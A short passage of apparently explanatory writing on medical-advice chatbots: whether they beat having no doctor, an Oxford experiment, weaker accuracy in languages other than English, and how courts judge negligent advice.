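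When someone cannot see a doctor, it is fair to compare a tool with having no professional advice, but the tool still has to help people make better decisions than they would without it. The strict setting in the example of 10,000 users would not do that, and the chatbots in the Oxford experiment did no better than people's usual sources of advice.

Chatbots may also be less reliable for the patients who most need an alternative to a doctor. DeVerna and colleagues cite evidence that answers in languages other than English are substantially less accurate and less consistent. A regulator that accepted a lower standard to improve access would therefore need test results in the languages these patients speak.

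A court asks whether the advice met a reasonable standard, not whether it was better than nothing. But someone without access to care may find it harder to win a claim, because a company can argue that correct advice would have made no difference if they could not afford to follow it.
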